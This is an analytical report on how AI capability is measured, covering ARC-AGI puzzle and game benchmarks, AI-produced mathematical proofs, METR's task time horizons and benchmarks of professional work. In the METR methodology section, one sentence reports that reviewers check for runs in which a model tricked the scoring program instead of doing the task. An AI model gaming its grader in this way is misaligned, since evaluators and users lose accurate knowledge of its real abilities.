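where H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. If S is 1,000 bits long and it takes 300 bits to turn T into S, the difficulty is 0.3. It is zero if the practice solution already works in the test.

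The simplest rule that fits past examples sometimes fails on new ones. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it is wrong if the next point, at −0.1, turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the new point right.

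Nobody can apply this definition directly to a language model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, and nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on. Chollet instead designed a practical test that requires as little prior knowledge as possible. It assumes only what some developmental psychologists think people are born with: a sense that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, that small collections have a number, and that shapes have insides and outsides.

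### Coloured grids

The first version of that test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), came out with the 2019 paper. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder one. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of grids of coloured squares. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the grid contains coloured objects and a framed area with holes. The test-taker has to crop the grid to the framed area, resize the objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape.

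Chollet and colleagues tried out candidate tasks on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved. "Solvable by humans" here means that some people can solve a task without special training. Averaged over the final tasks, people succeeded in 75% of attempts. Experience in programming, mathematics or puzzles did not clearly predict who would do well, which suggests that the tasks don't depend on specialist knowledge.

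In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5% as noise. By that December, the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and that Chollet co-founded. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scored 95.8% in November 2026.

Scores on the original ARC rose sharply when systems began to adapt during the test itself, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Size alone does not explain this rise, because the best scores stayed around 34% between 2020 and early 2024 while developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000.

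Practice may explain part of it, though. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could get round the test's defences by having a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzle files represent each colour by a number, and the prompt did not mention colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the convention in ARC data. The model had clearly been trained on data in this format, though not necessarily on the secret tasks. The 95.8% is therefore hard to read as a pure measure of learning something new.

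### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still pictures with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to win by luck, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Anyone can play 25 of them online, but official scores come from private games that the designers made different from the public ones.

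The score depends on how many actions the system needs, so blind trial and error earns very little. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, it scores (h/a)² on that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last five fifteenths. A score of 67% could come from finishing every level with about 22% more actions than the baseline, or from matching the baseline on the first four levels and never finishing the fifth.

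The foundation set the baseline by paying members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. This leaves out people who got stuck, so a typical person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs of the public games that the average tester scored 48%.

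No frontier model reached 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43% two months later. Scores then rose very fast.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
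| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the later figures come from ARC Prize's results table, which lists each GPT generation as a single entry. The table does not name the setup behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it must be an adapted one, because *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model got 79% on the standard setup. The 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra is ARC Prize's figure, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

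### What the adapted setup changes

By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on games that members of the public often finish in under ten minutes. OpenAI found that the low score was largely a memory problem. The standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh on every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see how the game had begun.

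The adapted setup keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison, covering both setups at six levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup. On the adapted one, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Unexpectedly, "none" also beat "low" on the standard setup, by 35.2% to 17.5%, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes its reasoning in its replies, which the standard setup keeps. If so, a good part of the standard score depends on where the model writes its reasoning.

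Whether the two scores measure the same thing depends on what the test is for. The foundation has good reason to distrust special setups, because people can build their own solutions into them. *ARC-AGI-3* cites a setup that researchers at Duke University built. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had evidently built in ideas that worked for the first game but not the second.

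OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain nothing about the games. The same settings run in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool. Human players also keep their train of thought between moves. The adapted score seems fairer for judging whether a complete system can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard setup also requires the model to choose what to write down for later. It puts every company's models under the same conditions, which was ARC Prize's defence of it when The Decoder covered the dispute. ARC Prize now reports the two scores separately.

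In the same setup, the score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, in under two months. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% mixes two setups. With the same two advantages that GPT-6 Astra had when it scored 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, on the easier public games. Most of the difference between those two scores must come from the newer model, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far.

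With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By this measure, which the test's designers chose in advance, the model learns these games faster than people do. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. Replays show that the model invented a compact notation for each game to record where things are, what each control does and which moves to make next.

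Counting actions measures only one kind of efficiency, however. The adapted runs cost over $300 per game, whereas the human testers cost about $13. More importantly for Chollet's definition, the count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out everything the model did in training. In the six months between the releases of ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra, developers could have generated thousands of similar games for training, a risk that *ARC-AGI-3* describes. Whether anyone did so is not public. The private games are unlike the public ones, which limits how much such training could help, but practice at exploring unfamiliar games in general might still help a good deal.

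Contest entries show how much deliberate preparation can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around a free Chinese model that runs offline on a single graphics card for ARC-AGI-3. It tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on the one for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where the previous year's winner scored 24%. The system does learn within each game, but much of the credit for these results belongs to engineers who knew what kind of test was coming and supplied what Chollet calls prior knowledge.

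### New mathematics in autumn 2026

No developer can train a model on the answers to unsolved problems, which gives them an advantage over puzzles as a test of novelty. AI settled three famous unsolved problems within six weeks.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no choices can be made so that they satisfy every constraint on a list, where each constraint involves three of the choices. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods have long existed, but in all of them the exponent still grew in proportion to n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that this is unavoidable. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made refutation, a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. As a made-up example, with 10,000 choices, an exponent of n/10 gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while an exponent of √n gives 2¹⁰⁰. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed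 the hypothesis and have now lost that support. Whether 3-SAT has a truly fast solution, the question known as P versus NP, is still open.

The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people soon understood the idea and didn't have to rely only on the computer's check. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

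**The Riemann hypothesis.** There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too many, without requiring anyone to find the primes. The Riemann hypothesis implies that such errors always stay small compared with the number of primes. If it is true, the error is at most about 550 up to a million, and at most about 1.1 million up to a trillion, where there are 37.6 billion primes. Mathematicians had checked this for enormous ranges, but they cannot check every number.

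This result depended more on a human than the other two did. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, says he chose where to look, first in an easier area of mathematics and then in one where he thought he could combine two ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checking programs the next day, and it passed.

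A checker of this kind confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions. Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, on the day of the announcement, that experts still had to confirm that the statement proved in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics have since endorsed the result as a proof of the classical conjecture. Nobody yet has a version that people can read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

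When a globe spins, every point on it moves except those on its axis. The axis is an invariant subspace, a part of the space that the motion maps into itself. In any space of finite dimension above one, every linear transformation has such a part, provided that the coordinates may be complex numbers. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the same is true in Hilbert space, the simplest infinite-dimensional setting, a question known as the invariant subspace problem. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that shows it is not true by constructing a transformation with no invariant subspace apart from the two trivial ones (the zero point alone and the whole space). *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's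 researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer checks.

### Are models only repeating their training data?

These results show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. No existing text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The 3-SAT result is even clearer evidence, because much published work assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a model that only repeated its training data would have repeated that assumption.

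A sceptic can still make a weaker claim, that models find new combinations of known techniques but cannot go beyond them. This is much harder to test, and it may well be true of the three proofs, though it is also true of most mathematics done by people. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the weaker claim, because knowing mathematical techniques is little help in a game whose goal you don't know. The theorems and the games also make up for each other's weaknesses as evidence. The theorems are certainly new, but their proofs draw on a vast body of knowledge that the models had absorbed. The games need hardly any knowledge, but a developer could have prepared a model using similar ones.

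Neither shows that AI learns as efficiently as people do if training counts as experience. A mathematician reads a tiny fraction of what Claude has read. By Chollet's definition, a model could prove theorems that no person can prove and still be less intelligent than human mathematicians. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt the definition. How a system acquired its abilities may not matter much to someone who wants to know what it can do, but it matters more to someone who wants to predict how it will perform in a field where training data is scarce.

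A more practical limit is that success on every one of these tasks can be clearly checked. A game registers when the player finishes a level, and Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring of 2026 that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Results on the foundation's own games have since undermined the knowledge condition, at least for small, self-contained worlds, but the games do give exact feedback. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated that the model builds symbolic representations of the games, an approach he had promoted for years, but wrote that the key question is how robust this ability is. He expected the model to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

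The early evidence from open-ended work fits that expectation. Mowshowitz collected users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and found them mostly negative. He says it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to grasp what the user wanted. Users' complaints are anecdotal, but there is firmer evidence from Epoch AI, which found that neither this model nor any of its rivals met its standard for staff on ordinary research work. ARC-AGI-3 was built to test whether a player can work out an unstated goal, but in its games the player finds out within minutes whether the guess was right.

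## How long a task can AI finish by itself?

People often finish a game in ARC-AGI-3 in under ten minutes. Most paid work takes far longer, and whoever does it has to remember the plan, notice when a step has gone wrong and fix it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

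*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. In a summary with the same title, METR (2025) explains that it measured task length because AI agents, models that act in many steps with software tools, seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single one. At the time, agents could not reliably do even the computer work of a remote assistant.

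### How METR measures a time horizon

The 2025 study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. The other seven are AI research problems from RE-Bench, which take about eight hours each. A program scores every task.

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
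|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Say which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster by moving work to a graphics card |

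METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who finished it, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The 2025 study used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Where METR has no reliable timings, it asks experts for an estimate or uses the time people took when they checked the task for faults.

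The models then attempt the same tasks. METR now gives each model six tries per task, with limits on time and the amount of text. Reviewers look for tries where the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the model's 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the estimated chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

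When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped formula for its Capabilities Index, with a model's capability in place of log₂ h and a benchmark's difficulty in place of log₂ t. Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores. METR bases it on how long tasks take people, so its result is in hours and minutes, which are easier to picture than points on an index.

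### How reliable is a model with a 16-hour horizon?

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8, so the model would succeed on a 32-hour task 35% of the time.

A model that finishes half of all 16-hour tasks may be dependable only on very short ones. For an 80% chance of success, the odds must be four to one, so the task must be ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours long. For a 99% chance, the odds must be 99 to one, so the task must be ln 99 / 0.6 = 7.7 doublings shorter, or only about five minutes long.

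METR's published figures show a similar gap between 50% and 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For GPT-5, METR's original figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of curve. In the example above, a slope of 0.5 would cut the 99% horizon from about five minutes to under two, and a slope of 0.8 would raise it to about 18. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

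### What the hours refer to

A 16-hour horizon measures difficulty on METR's own set of tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It does not mean that the model can do any 16 hours of human work, and it is not direct evidence of how well the model would do at tax law or event planning.

On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, so the model itself does not work for 16 hours. Agents are faster partly because they often write a program in one go, where a person would revise it repeatedly.

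A long task, in METR's sense, is also hard to split into shorter ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical METR task that takes several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 50% is also an average over very different tasks. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's original horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only with the last group. An employer who learns from experience which tasks the model can do, and gives it those, will see it succeed much more than half the time.

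### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold each year. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a post by Cotra, a METR researcher.

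| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

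(METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so some later lists differ slightly.)

On the January suite, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR changed suites, its estimate for this version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite.

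Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. METR assumed a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a flexible curve instead. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

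This flat stretch doesn't explain the fast growth of recent years, because the horizon grew even faster after the best models had crossed it. They crossed it between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the horizon doubled slightly more often than every six months. In the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every three months, even though each doubling should have been harder.

### Running out of long tasks

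To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails. When a model passes nearly every task, the 50% point lies beyond most of them, so the estimate depends on a few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite.

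Longer tasks would solve this, but timing people on them takes a great deal of work. A month of work is about 167 hours, so timing three people on one month-long task would take roughly 500 hours. Five such tasks would take about as many hours as all the human attempts in the 2025 study.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that METR published on 20 November 2026, describes a new suite of tasks. The suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the suite's completion times for people are estimates. METR thus accepted less certain task lengths to get tasks that the best models can still fail.

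Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. If the working week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures are, and the usual five-to-one ratio between 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the model's 80% horizon is about one working day.

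The original chart showed task length doubling every seven months, though press accounts of the update give the figure as four. Four months is close to METR's later figure for models since 2023, so progress has been much faster than the 2025 trend implied. Cotra also expected slower growth. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

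Many of the human times in METR's data are guesses, but the original analysis treats each one as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time is far more trustworthy than the horizons. It allowed for errors in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were all unusually slow or unusually fast.

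If the human time recorded for every task is twice what it should be, every model's horizon doubles too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. Kwa and colleagues made a similar point about errors as large as tenfold. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a tenfold error changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about a year.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the doubling time as well. This could happen if METR's estimates are consistently too high or consistently too low, and further off for month-long tasks than for day-long ones. It could also happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but that the public data are too limited to test. The longest tasks would then take a typical professional longer than METR's figures indicate, and the true growth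 would be faster than its chart shows.

METR has already begun to rely on other evidence. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and reliably. It based this judgment mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic told it. Outsiders cannot always inspect such evidence. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

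### Newcomers and insiders

The people METR times have the right skills but are new to the project. An employee who maintains a piece of software knows its history and its usual faults, and may guess the cause of a bug before opening a file. Kwa and colleagues found that on a small set of real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

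If that range held more widely, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take an insider between about 50 minutes and a little over three hours. METR accepts this, and advises people to think of its two-hour tasks as work a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do all the work a professional does in a day. On METR's own software, the agents' success rates were consistent with their horizons when METR measured task length by the contractors' times, but not when it used the maintainers' times.

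Counting only successful attempts biases the result in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of people who finished, although nearly half the attempts on the longer tasks failed. If someone gives up after ten hours, that time is left out, even though it shows that the task is hard. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. This correction is much smaller than the gap between contractors and maintainers.

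### Tidy tasks and real work

For its chart, METR chooses tasks that are self-contained and precisely described, and that a program can score. In most jobs, people have to deal with colleagues, and no program can tell whether they have done well. The chart therefore doesn't show that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and business people keep posting the chart online, often suggesting that such a replacement may be coming.

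Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect by rating the longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. They also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public software projects, and again found exponential growth, with a shorter doubling time.

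METR gives a similar answer to the complaint that nearly all its tasks involve software. In follow-up work, it found exponential growth in other fields too, though the horizons were very different. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so the same model could manage tasks of many hours in one field and only a few minutes in another.

METR responds to both points that the horizon is lower on other kinds of work but grows at about the same rate. If so, AI will reach any given horizon on ordinary work after a delay. If growth on ordinary work is slower, the gap will keep widening. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some reason to expect slower growth. It found acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, which AI companies have targeted. Programs can check answers in these fields, so developers can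 automatically reward a model for correct ones during training. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way where answers are harder to check.

Data on how AI companies use their own models challenge METR's chart most directly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on those in METR's original suite.

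Naam's ratios don't compare two measurements of the same thing. The long horizons are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index converted into hours, not METR's results for these models, and the index has no firmly established units. The human times may not be comparable either. If the companies' figures are based on how long their own staff would take, the difference METR found between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a gap of roughly two to eight times.

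An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a tenth of the tasks employees assign are impossible, a model must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR keeps impossible tasks out of its suite by having people complete each task at least once.

Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the extrapolations or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, would predict. A constant difference between insiders and newcomers cannot explain this widening gap. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may have started assigning harder tasks as the models improved. If the same pattern appears over a year or at several companies, METR could no longer say that real work follows the same trend after a delay.

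### Tasks that need judgment

In the November update, METR also tried to test work that a program cannot score, using a few tasks that call for judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. But the same article says METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If both statements are accurate, METR's bar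 must be somewhat below what its staff would find useful.

The failure to produce a useful evaluation is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because many proposals by human researchers presumably fail too. A small batch of rejected AI proposals would be strong evidence of a gap if METR's staff would accept half of the proposals from experienced colleagues, but weak evidence if they would reject 19 out of 20. The result on philosophical arguments is more informative because it includes a comparison with people, though scoring arguments is further from what most employers need.

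Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied how people evaluate AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. A program can score coding attempts automatically, but a METR researcher has to read each proposed evaluation and decide whether she would use it.

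## Can AI do professional work to an employee's standard?

Several groups test AI on the kind of work that clients and employers pay for. Some pay people who know the work to judge the results, while others have an AI model grade them. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of these benchmarks, which appear first in the table below. The best scores vary widely, mainly because the tasks and standards differ.

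| Test | Where the tasks come from | Human time per task | Who grades, and how | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts wrote 1,320 tasks for 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts choose between the AI's work and a professional's | 74% wins or ties (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers had already sold these 240 projects to clients | 29 hours | People decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% of projects (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
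| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote 480 tasks | 2 hours | An AI model checks the answer against a list of facts | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| JobBench | 130 tasks from 35 occupations | Not known | A list of about 36 yes-or-no criteria per task | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own work | 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly | Not known | Epoch grades by hand against what it requires of employees | 65% of requirements in October 2026, 82% in November |

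### GDPval and the comparison with experts

OpenAI designed GDPval to cover a wide range of office work. The company started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote from a spreadsheet of prices, following World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim.

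A human professional does each task too. Expert judges then compare the two versions and pick the better one or call a tie. OpenAI doesn't tell them which version came from the AI, because knowing could bias them against it or in its favour. This blinding is imperfect, since an experienced judge may recognise a model's phrasing or layout.

In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. Brand and Burnham add the two together to get 74%. That figure should be compared with 57% rather than 50%, because two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win 43%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that, winning more than twice as often as it lost, and OpenAI and its rivals have released much stronger models since.

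Other evidence shows that AI is good at short written tasks. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) asked workers to rate AI's performance on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations, and collected more than 17,000 ratings. Performance was high and rose steadily across a wide range of tasks, rather than jumping on a few.

GDPval has some weaknesses as a test of usable work. Brand and Burnham point out that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the experts made their choices. An expert who has to send a price quote to a customer would check the prices, while one who only has to pick the better document might go by how professional it looks. About 5% of the tasks also assume a date that has passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

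### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real commissions. Experienced freelancers on Upwork supplied their clients' briefs, the input files and the work they had delivered. The clients had paid about $600 per project on average. One wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice-over. Graders must be able to judge the work by looking or listening, so the index contains a lot of design, video and audio and much less of the writing and analysis that make up most of GDPval.

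The index's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

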